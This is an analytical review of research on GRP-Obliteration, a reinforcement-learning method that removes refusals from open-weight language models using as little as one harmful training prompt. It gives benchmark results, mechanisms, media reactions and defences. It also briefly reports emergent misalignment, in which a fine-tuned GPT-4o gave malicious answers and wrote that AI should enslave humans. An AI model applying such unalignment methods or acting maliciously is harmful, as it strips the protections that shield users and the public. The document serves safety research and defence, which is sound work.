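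GRPO also lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by almost six points, though SFT lowered it by more than twice as much. In the DeepSeek model, SFT and GRPO raised accuracy by about the same amount. The damage from SFT therefore depends on the model, the answers and the training settings. Feng's figure of 33.2 is not typical of SFT, which did little damage in Yang's 2023 experiments, for example.

### The question of priority

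All the main components of GRP-Oblit had been published by October 2025. Feng's and Liu's teams had each used GRPO on harmful prompts without answers, with rewards based on a model's scores of the results. Both teams found that the trained models kept most of their abilities. Outside safety research, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* had shown in April 2025 that a single math problem could be enough for this kind of training.

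The paper by Russinovich and colleagues, in its version of February 5, 2026, cites none of the five earlier papers on harmful reinforcement learning, nor the one on a single math problem. On reinforcement learning, its related-work section covers studies of poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the feedback that a developer trains on, and SEMA, a method for learning to write multi-turn jailbreaks. Neither retrains a finished model to stop refusing. Liu and colleagues discuss Rosati, Cao and Wallace but do not cite *Token Buncher*, which appeared two months before their own paper.

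The omission makes GRP-Oblit look like a larger step than it was. The paper criticizes earlier fine-tuning attacks for needing curated data and degrading utility, but Liu's experiments used 64 prompts without answers and left most of the models as capable as before. The paper compares GRP-Oblit only with abliteration and TwinBreak, so it does not show whether the method works better than earlier reinforcement learning attacks.

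Later papers differ in how they credit this work. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (April 2026) treats GRPO on prompts without answers as one of three standard ways to change a model's weights, alongside harmful SFT and abliteration. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) credit Cao, *Token Buncher* and *HarmRLVR* with showing that reinforcement learning can damage safety training more severely than SFT, and Microsoft with showing that one prompt is enough. However, only *Token Buncher* and *HarmRLVR* include an SFT attack, so crediting Cao with that comparison is too generous.

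Cao claimed success with as few as one prompt, but tested only two kinds of harm. Liu's 64 prompts came from 16 categories, so the models had been trained to comply with many kinds of harmful request before the test. Neither study shows whether training on a single request also makes a model comply with entirely different kinds of request.

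## What Microsoft tested and what it found

Russinovich and colleagues trained each language model on one harmful request and tested it on hundreds of others, most of which concerned different kinds of harm. This training removed most refusals in all fifteen models. Their evidence that GRP-Oblit works better than abliteration is weaker, because much of the difference comes from four models in one family.

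### Models, methods and benchmarks

The fifteen models have 7 to 20 billion parameters and belong to six families: GPT-OSS, Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Qwen and DeepSeek's distilled models. The distilled models are Llama and Qwen models trained further on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Only some of the fifteen reason before answering. GPT-OSS-20B is a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of its parameters for each token.

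The team trained each of the fifteen models twice from its original state, once on a full set of harmful prompts (GRP-Oblit) and once on a single prompt asking for a fake news article that could cause panic (GRP-Oblit-1). For comparison, the team tested publicly released abliterated copies of the models and reported TwinBreak results for ten of the fifteen.

The five safety benchmarks differ in size and in how they grade answers:

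| Benchmark | Requests | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | LlamaGuard, a safety classifier |
| HarmBench (validation set) | 100 | LlamaGuard |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | LlamaGuard |
| Sorry-Bench | 450 | A judge trained for this benchmark |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | A trained scorer that rates each answer from 0 to 1 |

Six other benchmarks measure utility: MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande (both tests of common sense), and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit.

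### The overall score

The overall score is a model's average ASR multiplied by its relative utility. Qwen3-14B after training on one prompt is a useful example. Its five safety results were 96.8, 97.1, 97.0, 96.0 and 63.7, which average 90.1%. Dividing each of its six utility scores by the original model's score gives 1.00, 0.77, 0.98, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.99, with an average of 0.92. The overall score is therefore

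0.901 × 0.92 ≈ 0.83

When trained on the full set of prompts, this model had a lower ASR, 86.0%, but lost hardly any utility, so its overall score was higher, at 0.86.

On average, GRP-Oblit scored 81%, GRP-Oblit-1 79%, abliteration 69% and TwinBreak 58%. The next table shows the calculation above applied to the paper's benchmark results for each model. This gives averages of 84%, 80%, 69% and 60%, so the team probably combined the benchmarks slightly differently. The order of the methods is the same.

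| Model | Unaltered | GRP-Oblit | GRP-Oblit-1 | Abliteration | TwinBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55 | 82 | 71 | 86 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59 | 77 | 79 | 75 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 40 | 85 | 84 | 73 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 82 | 85 | 78 | not reported |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 86 | 78 | 77 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 | 84 | 75 | 73 | 24 |
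| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 84 | 89 | 61 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 8B Instruct | 12 | 90 | 85 | 54 | not reported |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 25 | 75 | 73 | 54 | not reported |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 11 | 89 | 87 | 21 | not reported |
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 41 | 81 | 80 | 25 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 82 | 76 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 82 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19 | 88 | 76 | 94 | 23 |
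| Qwen3-14B | 18 | 86 | 83 | 91 | 77 |

GRP-Oblit-1 never scored below 71%, whereas abliteration ranged from 21% to 94%. After training on one prompt, every model also had an ASR of at least 76% on four separate benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench). Scores on StrongREJECT, which also depend on whether an answer is useful, were lower, from 46% to 72%.

The score does not subtract a model's original result, so the unaltered models average 22%. Two of the DeepSeek models already answered more than half of the harmful requests before they were altered, so a final score of 79% would reflect a much smaller change in one of them than in GPT-OSS-20B.

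Abliteration, which is older and needs less compute than GRP-Oblit-1, did best on the Qwen models. Its StrongREJECT scores on all four were between 73% and 79%, compared with 50% to 64% for GRP-Oblit-1.

### GPT-OSS-20B before and after one prompt

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused more consistently than almost any other model in the study. It complied with none of the HarmBench or JailbreakBench requests before training.

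| Benchmark | Unaltered | GRP-Oblit | GRP-Oblit-1 | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13.2 | 91.4 | 93.0 | 70.0 |
| AdvBench | 0.2 | 86.2 | 93.7 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench | 0.0 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0 | 77.0 | 91.0 | 96.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.2 | 60.8 | 45.7 | 18.3 |
| MMLU | 49.5 | 48.3 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| GSM8K | 79.1 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 78.5 |
| IFEval | 68.8 | 67.1 | 56.2 | 66.0 |

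Abliteration did better than GRP-Oblit-1 on the three benchmarks that LlamaGuard grades and worse on the other two. The abliterated copy probably seldom refused outright but often gave vague or poor answers, which would explain why it scored 98.0 on HarmBench and only 18.3 on StrongREJECT. GRP-Oblit-1 shows a milder form of the same pattern when compared with training on the full set. It scored 15 points lower on StrongREJECT but did better on the other four safety benchmarks.

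Sorry-Bench sorts its requests by type of harm, so its results can show how far the effect of one prompt spreads. The paper gives GPT-OSS-20B's results in 44 categories. Before training, the model complied with no requests in 25 of them. Afterwards its ASR was higher in every category and at least 80% in all but three: terrorism (70%), sexual crimes (60%) and violations of personal privacy (60%). Each category has only about ten requests, so each figure is rough, but the rise across all 44 is too large and consistent to be chance.

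The training prompt asks for fake news, which is also one of the test categories. The unaltered model complied with 20% of the requests in that category, and after training it complied with all of them. Microsoft calls the prompt relatively mild and finds it surprising that the effect spread to violence and crime. The mildness may have helped the method work, because GRPO has an easier start with a kind of request that the model already answers sometimes.

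### From a full set of prompts to one

For Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, the team repeatedly halved the training set until one prompt was left. The overall score stayed high throughout. Going from the full set to one prompt lowered it by about eight points for Gemma and three for Qwen, and raised it by about four for GPT-OSS. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu's team had found a similarly small decline when they cut the number of prompts from 64 to ten.

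The team also compared two full sets of prompts on the same three models. The average ASR differed by at most five points, and average utility stayed within 2% of the original, so the method does not depend on one particular set. But both sets came from benchmarks that the team also used for testing, so some of the full-set results may reflect requests already used in training. This overlap can hardly affect GRP-Oblit-1, which used a single training request.

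### What the training cost the models

Russinovich and colleagues write that GRP-Oblit typically keeps utility within a few percent of the original model. The averages support this, with relative utility at 0.99 after training on the full set and 0.97 after training on one prompt. But an average over six benchmarks can hide a large loss in one ability.

Single-prompt training weakened instruction following more than any other ability. IFEval scores fell in 13 of the 15 models, and the average across all 15 dropped from 62.5 to 54.2. The score of DeepSeek's distilled Llama model fell from 58.6 to 25.0. Training on the full set lowered the average by only two points. Perhaps a model trained on a single request for an article drifts towards writing articles, whatever format the user wants, though the paper's figures are not enough to confirm this.

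Math scores also fell in a few cases. Qwen3-14B's GSM8K score fell from 92.1 to 70.6 after single-prompt training but dropped less than one point after training on the full set. Both Ministral reasoning models' GSM8K scores fell by more than 25% after single-prompt training and by more than 30% after training on the full set.

Some scores rose implausibly. Ministral 3 8B Instruct, for example, went from 53.4 to 67.3 on MMLU after GRP-Oblit-1. Training a model to write fake news cannot teach it law or chemistry, so the test probably understated what the original model knew, perhaps because of how the model formatted its answers. Such gains raise the average and can offset real losses. GPT-OSS-20B has a relative utility of 1.02 after GRP-Oblit-1 even though it lost almost 13 points on IFEval.

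### An image model

The team also applied GRP-Oblit to a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, that other researchers had trained to avoid harmful images. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. It cannot refuse in words, so safety training can only change the images it produces. The training procedure was broadly the same. The model generated several images for each prompt, and a safety classifier scored them.

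After training on 200 sexual prompts, the model produced harmful images for nearly 90% of new sexual prompts, up from 56%. The high starting rate means its safety training was already weak.

The effect spread much less than in the language models, with smaller and less consistent increases in harmful outputs for violent and disturbing prompts. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model learned about many kinds of harm in pretraining and only has to stop refusing, whereas an image model may never have learned to draw some harmful subjects well, or may have partly lost the ability in safety training.

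Ten sexual prompts had much the same effect as 200. The paper reports no smaller number for images, so the claim about a single prompt applies only to language models. DDPO, an older reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, produced only a modest increase with the same ten prompts. Image quality and the match between image and prompt barely changed on 1,000 everyday captions.

The image experiment used the same classifier to reward the model and to grade its final images. This is a weakness because, if the model learned to produce harmless images that were misclassified as harmful, the result would look like successful unalignment. The language experiments used separate benchmarks to guard against this problem, but the only such check on the image experiment is a few published examples.

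### How fair the comparison with other methods is

The abliterated copies came from four outside publishers, one of which made twelve of them. The copies vary widely in quality, and the worst are in the Ministral family. The copy of Ministral 3 14B Reasoning did as badly on the utility benchmarks as the broken copy of the 14B Instruct model. Different publishers made these two copies, so the cause might be something they had in common, such as the model's design or the way the team loaded the files, rather than one careless edit.

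A third Ministral comparison seems to use the wrong model. The abliterated copy's name dates it to October 2024, but the unaltered model belongs to the later Ministral 3 series. If the name is accurate, readers can learn little about abliteration from the difference between the two.

These four models account for nearly all of abliteration's deficit. Over the other eleven, the calculation used above gives 83.5% for GRP-Oblit, 80.1% for GRP-Oblit-1 and 79.9% for abliteration. Leaving out the whole family favors abliteration, because a method that breaks some models should score lower. The fourth Ministral copy also did badly, with no obvious mistake in the comparison to explain it. Still, GRP-Oblit-1 has no clear advantage over abliteration on the models where abliteration worked.

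The team also tuned GRP-Obliteration's training settings for each model family to protect utility, but used the abliterated copies as published. Young's later experiments show how much the choice of edit can matter. The comparison would be more informative if both methods had received the same amount of tuning.

TwinBreak's average of 58% comes from fewer models, ten in all, excluding GPT-OSS and the Ministral family. It averaged 75% on seven of them. It hardly worked on Gemma 3 12B, raising the ASR on AdvBench from 4.8% to 7.3%. It badly damaged the other two, including Qwen3-8B, whose GSM8K score fell from 87.6 to 3.6. Krauß and colleagues had reported no such failures in their own tests. Their method may not suit these three models, or it may need adjustments that the Microsoft team did not make.

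The comparison also leaves out supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Behind Harmful Compliance* later compared all three families of method, using harmful prompts from the same collection for SFT and GRPO. The experiments in *Token Buncher* and *HarmRLVR* suggest that GRP-Oblit would probably beat SFT on average, but neither paper tested training on a single prompt.

### What one prompt leaves open

The paper reports results for only one prompt, and its appendix adds no others. It therefore shows that one prompt can be enough, but not that any harmful prompt would be. A request that a model refuses in the same way every time would give GRPO nothing to reinforce. A request with a very narrow answer might change the model's behaviour less broadly. If the team tried several prompts and chose the most effective, results for a typical prompt would be lower than the published ones.

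The per-model table also gives only one figure for each result, without showing how much it would vary if the team repeated the training. GRPO samples answers randomly, and with only one prompt, an unlucky start is less likely to average out. Similar results on fifteen models make the main finding unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between GRP-Oblit-1 and another method on one model mean little.

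None of the models Microsoft tested has more than 20 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models have many times that number. OpenAI's earlier experiment on its 120-billion-parameter model suggests that size does not fully protect a model, but it is not known whether one prompt would be enough for a model that large.

To limit misuse, Russinovich and colleagues do not publish their code, but they offer access on request for legitimate research. The paper's public record lists only the original version of February 5, 2026, so it contains no correction or reply addressing the questions about the Ministral baselines.

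At least one other group has used the method. *Fool's Gold*, an August 2026 paper about a defence for open-weight models, applied GRP-Obliteration to Qwen3-14B, both by retraining all the weights and by training a small set of added parameters. Without the defence, the retrained models answered fluently, and only 7% to 8% of their answers contained a fatal flaw, an error that would make the answer useless. This supports Microsoft's finding that the method leaves a model able to answer competently, at least for one of the fifteen models.

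The same experiment exposes a limit of the benchmarks. The defended model had learned to give convincing but wrong answers once someone removed its refusals. Retraining all its weights with GRP-Obliteration earned a high reward, 0.854, yet more than half of the resulting answers had fatal flaws. The judge rewarded compliance and detail but did not check facts. Microsoft's five safety benchmarks don't check facts either, so a high ASR shows that a model complies and sounds competent, but not that its instructions would work.

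### Public reactions and the "single prompt" headlines

Many news reports gave the impression that typing one sentence into a chatbot disables its safeguards. TechRadar's headline was *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt*. McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Uncovers ‘One-Prompt’ Trick That Breaks AI Safety Controls*, begins by suggesting that one prompt may make advanced models ignore their limits. SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find* concludes that even mild prompts "can be weaponized". All three articles also mention training or rewards, but a reader who saw only the headlines would be misled.

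When a user types the prompt, an ordinary model refuses or writes the article, and its next answer is as safe as before. The refusals disappear only after someone trains the model on that prompt and rewards the harmful answers.

Some expert comments showed the same confusion. In CSO Online's *Single prompt breaks AI safety in 15 major language models* (2026), Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called it a red flag that "just a manipulative prompt" could disable a model's basic guardrails. The same article later explains that the technique requires access to training, unlike prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads.

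David Brauchler, who leads AI security at the consultancy NCC Group, told TechInformed that people already knew how to remove refusals from a released model by "ablation", that Microsoft's technique optimizes this process, and that it affects models people run on their own hardware but not online chatbots. He is right that the threat was old, but calling the method an optimization of ablation is misleading. GRP-Oblit retrains the model, whereas ablation deletes a direction from the model's internal representations. Microsoft did not test services that let customers train a hosted model by reinforcement learning, which fall between Brauchler's two cases. He advised people to stop relying on the model for security and to build controls around it that would still work if an attacker had taken it over.

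McCann quotes a more alarming view from Ilya Kabanov, a researcher at MIT Sloan's cybersecurity lab. Kabanov pointed out that open models come close to the best closed ones, that nobody checks who downloads them, and that removing their guardrails is cheap. He expected a spike in fraud and cyberattacks in less than six months. Even if attacks did increase, it would be hard to attribute the rise to this method, because abliterated models had been freely available for well over a year.

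Microsoft advised companies that adapt models for their work to test safety as well as ability after each round of training. Sakshi Grover of the research firm IDC told CSO Online that alignment can degrade during customization, the stage in which many businesses are investing most. Testing after fine-tuning is sensible, but the experiments by Qi and colleagues are better evidence for it than GRP-Oblit, because a company would not normally reward its model for complying with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on everyday instruction data, which is much closer to what such a company would do, weakened refusals without anyone intending it.

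## Why one prompt can change behaviour in every harm category

Microsoft trained GPT-OSS-20B on a single request for fake news, and the model then complied more often in all 44 of Sorry-Bench's categories, including malware and violent crime. This is most likely because a model refuses all kinds of harmful requests in much the same way, so training that weakens one refusal weakens the others. GRPO can start this change from one prompt if the model already complies with that prompt sometimes.

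### A shared refusal mechanism

A simplified model shows how the effect can spread. Suppose that a language model computes a refusal score s for each request x as a weighted sum of the request's features h(x):

s(x) = w · h(x)

and refuses with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)). Training that lowers the score for x changes the weights w along h(x). If the score for x falls by δ, the score for another request x′ therefore falls by

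δ × (h(x) · h(x′)) ÷ (h(x) · h(x))

Let the three features stand for harm in general, misinformation and malware. A fake news request has the features (2, 1, 0), a malware request has (2, 0, 1), and the weights are (2.5, 1, 1). Both requests score 6, so the model refuses each 99.8% of the time. Training on the fake news request lowers its score by 10, to −4. The fraction in the formula is 4/5, so the malware score falls by 8, to −2. The model then refuses the malware request only 12% of the time. If the two requests had no features in common, the malware score would not have changed.

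Real models are more complicated than this, but several earlier findings suggest that their refusals overlap heavily. Abliteration stops many kinds of refusal by removing one direction. Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal, but adding any of them had much the same effect. Refusals also tend to begin with the same few words, whatever the request.

Russinovich and colleagues looked for a change in this shared mechanism with two tests on Google's Gemma models. In the first, they asked a model to rate the harmfulness of 100 Sorry-Bench requests from 0 to 9. They took the probability p(i) that the model gave to each digit and computed an expected rating:

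E = Σ i × p(i)

The mean rating was 7.97 for the original model and 5.96 after training on the fake news prompt. Ratings fell for 93 requests and rose for only three, so a few extreme cases cannot explain the change.

The team suggests that training altered the model's general notion of harmfulness. This is plausible, but the altered model still rated the average request well above the middle of the scale, so it had not stopped recognizing harm. The expected rating would also fall if the model had become less certain. For example, if the altered model spread 58% of its probability evenly over the ten digits and distributed the rest as before, the mean would also be about 5.96. The paper reports no ratings of harmless requests, which could separate the two explanations because uncertainty would push those ratings up.

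It is also unclear which model gave the ratings. The paper names Gemma 3 12B and describes it as complying with less than 1% of AdvBench requests. But in the paper's results, the rate is 4.8% for Gemma 3 12B and 0.6% for Gemma 2 9B, and the next test is described as "again" using Gemma 2 9B.

For the second test, the team recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations on 62 harmful and 100 harmless requests. From these they computed a four-dimensional "refusal subspace" for the original model and another for the altered model. Abliteration uses only a single refusal direction. They then removed or swapped the subspaces while a model responded to 42 AdvBench requests. This was evidently the original model, since it refused all 42 without intervention. The counts and 95% intervals below are calculated from the refusal rates in the paper.

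| Change to the activations | Refusals | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 42 | 100% | 92–100% |
| Original subspace removed | 12 of 42 | 28.6% | 17–44% |
| Altered model's subspace removed | 26 of 42 | 61.9% | 47–75% |
| Original subspace removed, altered model's inserted | 20 of 42 | 47.6% | 33–62% |

The difference between 12 and 26 refusals is too large to be chance, so the original model's refusals depended more on its own subspace than on the altered model's. The difference between 12 and 20 is less certain, because it could be chance if each count came from a separate sample. All the counts used the same 42 requests, but the paper does not compare them request by request.

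The two subspaces were 29.2 degrees apart on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 90 (perpendicular). The Microsoft team calls this a significant rotation. The subspaces also overlap heavily, because two random four-dimensional subspaces in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular. Some of the 29.2 degrees may be estimation error, since the team used only 62 harmful requests to estimate each subspace. The paper doesn't report computing the original model's subspace twice from different requests, which would show how large that error is.

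The second test shows what the original model's refusals depend on, but not why the altered model complies. Putting the original subspace back into the altered model would have been the most direct test of that, because refusals should return if losing the subspace caused the compliance. Each test used only one Gemma model, so the results are consistent with a shared mechanism but add little to the evidence from abliteration, which researchers have tried on many models.

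### Reinforcing answers the model already gives

A shared mechanism can explain how the change spreads across harm categories, but GRPO also needs answers with different scores, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same. Research on mathematics shows how one prompt can provide enough variation.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, training on a single geometry problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. An algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail worked about as well. Before training, the model usually got everything in that problem right up to the last step, a cube root. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place,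 and 6.3% were 12.8, the slightly wrong answer that the reward counted as correct. At that rate, about 41% of groups of eight answers would contain both rewarded and unrewarded ones.

The researchers tried 14 problems one at a time. Twelve of them raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. The model almost never produced the rewarded answer on those two, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard.

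The improvement also spread across subjects. Training on the geometry problem raised the algebra score from 37.1% to 89.5% and the number theory score from 24.2% to 83.9%. The geometry score rose less, from 39.0% to 63.4%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on a single math problem could improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology, though the choice of problem mattered.

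The researchers attribute much of this improvement to the model learning to put its answers in the expected format, rather than to new mathematical skill. Encouraging more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. Every math problem needs the right answer format, so a correction learned on one problem helps with all of them. A model that stops refusing one harmful request may stop refusing others for a similar reason.

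GPT-OSS-20B probably also produced some compliant answers that training could reinforce. Before training, it complied with 20% of Sorry-Bench's fake news requests. If each of its answers to the training prompt had the same chance of complying, 83% of groups of eight answers would have produced a learning signal. But the 20% comes from only about ten requests, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 51%, and the model may have complied with the training prompt more or less often than with those requests. The paper does not report how often any of the fifteen models complied with the training prompt at the start.

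Reinforcement of existing behaviour cannot explain the spread by itself. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B complied with none of the roughly 250 requests in 25 of the 44 categories, so its compliance rate there was probably about 1% or less. GRP-Oblit-1 never trained the model on such requests, so it can have changed the answers to them only through something they share with the fake news prompt.

Even a large, similar rise in ASR in every harm category does not show what shared change in the model caused it. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) used GRPO with several different rewards to make a model forget selected information. Models with similar benchmark scores sometimes behaved quite differently. Some, for example, only withheld the direct answer. What the model learned depended on the reward and on which answers it could already produce.

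### How safety training limits what GRPO can find

If GRPO can reinforce only what a model already produces, good safety training should offer some protection. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* tested this on 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. GRPO rewarded the models for satisfying simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful or agreement with their political views.

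In a setting where the model acted as a therapist, the larger chat models mostly learned to please users without encouraging harm. Chat models with about 7 billion parameters did little harm, but two models of that size without safety training became roughly as harmful as the smallest chat models. The protection therefore came from safety training and not from size alone. The researchers conclude that safety training had made harmful answers too rare for GRPO to find and reinforce.

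This protection was unreliable and hard to predict. In the two settings without a therapist role, larger models became more harmful than smaller ones. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no special harm towards susceptible users at the start, but the 4-billion-parameter model later showed more of it than even smaller models did. Sampling a model's answers before training may therefore not show how well it will resist becoming harmful.

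Safety training has less chance to help under GRP-Oblit because Microsoft's judge gives high scores only to answers that comply. The simulated users, by contrast, also rewarded harmless qualities, such as asking them questions, so a model could earn a high score safely.

*CHASE* (2026) used GRPO for the opposite purpose, to make models refuse more reliably. When none of a model's sampled answers to a prompt was a refusal, the researchers used SFT to train it on another model's refusals.

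### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also have broad effects of a different kind. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or disturbing answers to 20% of a set of innocent questions unrelated to code, compared with none for the original model. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. After the same kind of training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave malicious or disturbing answers at a rate of about 50%.

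This "emergent misalignment" differs from the loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues compared their models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but behaved badly without being asked to, while the models trained to comply did the reverse.

The reason may be what the training examples imply about the assistant. The broad misalignment did not appear when the team kept the same insecure code but had the user openly ask for it, for instance for teaching. An assistant seems malicious if it secretly adds flaws to someone's code, but only obedient if the user requested them.

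GRP-Oblit rewards a model for doing what the user openly asks, so it resembles the training that removed refusals without causing emergent misalignment. Russinovich and colleagues mention emergent misalignment as related work but do not report testing their models for it. A high ASR on harmful requests would not reveal it, because those tests include no innocent questions.

### Why the model keeps its other abilities

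Training on one prompt can change a model's response to almost any harmful request, yet GRP-Oblit-1 left average utility at 97% of its original level. Utility probably fell so little because the model learns from its own answers, which researchers call on-policy training.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose that a reward simply counts each answer as right or wrong, and that the model gives answer y with probability p(y). Let P be the total probability of all right answers. Keeping only the right answers the model produces gives a new distribution:

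q(y) = p(y) ÷ P for right answers, and 0 for all others

Of all the distributions that contain only right answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original:

KL(q ‖ p) = −log P

For example, suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9 and gives two compliant answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02. If the reward favours compliance, P is 0.1. Training on the model's own compliant answers makes it give A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, at a KL divergence of about 2.3. SFT that teaches the model always to give B would need a divergence of 3.9. SFT on a supplied answer that the model would have written only once in 10,000 attempts would need 9.2.

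These figures are for a whole answer. Even if the model at first complied only once in 1,000 attempts, the smallest possible divergence would be 6.9, or 0.023 per token over a 300-token answer. A complete switch from refusing to complying can therefore be a small average change per token.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest solution, under assumptions that a neural network does not strictly meet. Their experiments support the idea. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions and software tool use, with both SFT and GRPO and many settings. GRPO improved the new skill while scores on older benchmarks stayed nearly the same. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities. Microsoft also used five of the six older benchmarks to measure utility.

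Forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence on the new task, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Microsoft's loss, as written, learns only from above-average answers. Shenfeld's team found that training only on a model's own correct answers preserved its abilities about as well as GRPO, while a method that learned from both good and bad answers, all taken from outside the model, behaved like SFT. The result depended on where the answers came from, so GRP-Oblit should preserve utility similarly whether or not it also learns from refusals.

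Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed refusals. They measured how far each trained model had moved from the original:

| Training | KL divergence on harmful prompts | KL divergence on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GRPO | 0.03 | 0.02 |

GRPO moved the model about a sixth as far as SFT but removed more refusals. Its loss had no KL term, which penalizes moving away from the original model, so that penalty cannot explain the small change. Adding the term to the loss lowered the quality score for ordinary conversation from 7.73 to 7.50 out of 10, close to the original model's 7.48. Applying the penalty to the reward instead lowered the score to 7.34 and cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 96.86% to 87.21%. The KL term also made little difference when training on one math problem.

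Russinovich and colleagues include a KL term but don't report results without it, so its contribution to their method is unknown. It probably protects the model's other abilities only indirectly. As *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the KL term in GRPO covers only inputs from the current task. In GRP-Oblit-1, it therefore penalizes changes in how the model answers the fake news prompt, but doesn't directly penalize changes in how the model solves a math problem or follows a formatting instruction.

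### Disagreement about on-policy training

Later studies dispute how much on-policy training itself reduces forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions, and found that the learning rate mattered far more than whether the training answers came from the learning model or from outside. At the same learning rate, training on outside answers caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison.

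The learning rate cannot fully explain Feng's results on Qwen2.5-7B, because the SFT run that preserved the model's abilities also preserved most of its refusals.

The two sets of results may differ because distillation has a different target. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) examined a method in which a model writes its own answers but learns to match a teacher's prediction at every token. The paper proves that this generally moves the model further than necessary, because the teacher's predictions need not be the closest ones that would earn the reward. GRP-Oblit scores whole answers and has no teacher, so Shenfeld's argument applies to it more directly.

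It is also unclear how well the size of a change predicts the damage. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on math problems and found that both safety and helpfulness declined as KL divergence grew, though larger models lost less. But in a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models were almost equally far from the original by another measure of distance, yet one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. A third model, trained by reinforcement learning, was about as far away and forgot very little.

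None of these studies measured the loss of abilities after on-policy training on a single harmful prompt. Microsoft's results suggest that training on one prompt preserves a model's abilities less well than training on many, since it did more damage to instruction following. With only one prompt, the model's own answers and the KL term keep it close to its original behaviour on just one kind of task, so its behaviour on other tasks may change more.

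## Which defences work against which method

The available defences depend on who runs the training. The provider of a hosted fine-tuning service can screen the customer's data, intervene in the training and test the finished model before serving it. The developer of an open-weight model can act only before release, so any protection must be built into the weights. Attackers can study those weights and try again as often as they like.

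### Screening the training data

Providers of hosted fine-tuning check the data customers upload for harmful content. This can catch SFT on openly harmful examples, because the harmful answers are in the file. It is less likely to catch training sets without harmful content, such as the ten harmless questions that Xie and colleagues used to remove most refusals.

A provider that screens uploaded data has even less to find when the customer uses reinforcement learning, because the upload contains no harmful answers. The model writes them itself during training. The provider can still check the requests, but GRP-Oblit-1 uses only one, which Microsoft describes as relatively mild. The reward is the main evidence of what the customer wants the model to learn.

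Screening does nothing for open-weight models, because attackers who train on their own computers don't have to screen anything.

### Weights that resist supervised fine-tuning

A developer can also try to make the weights hard to retrain, which could protect both hosted and open-weight models. Most published methods simulate an SFT attack during safety training and adjust the model to make the attack less effective.

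Liu and colleagues tested one of these methods, T-Vaccine, on Llama-3-8B. T-Vaccine finds the layers that matter most for safety and disturbs them during safety training, so the model learns to refuse despite the disturbance. Before any attack, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.79% to 0.50%. When the team attacked the model with 64 harmful prompts, T-Vaccine cut the ASR by 14.68 percentage points after SFT but by only 6.70 points after GRPO. With a training set of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples, it cut the ASR by 5.98 points after SFT and did not lower it at all after GRPO. Even the largest reduction left most of the damage in place, since the ASR without the defence was 84% after SFT and 97% after GRPO.

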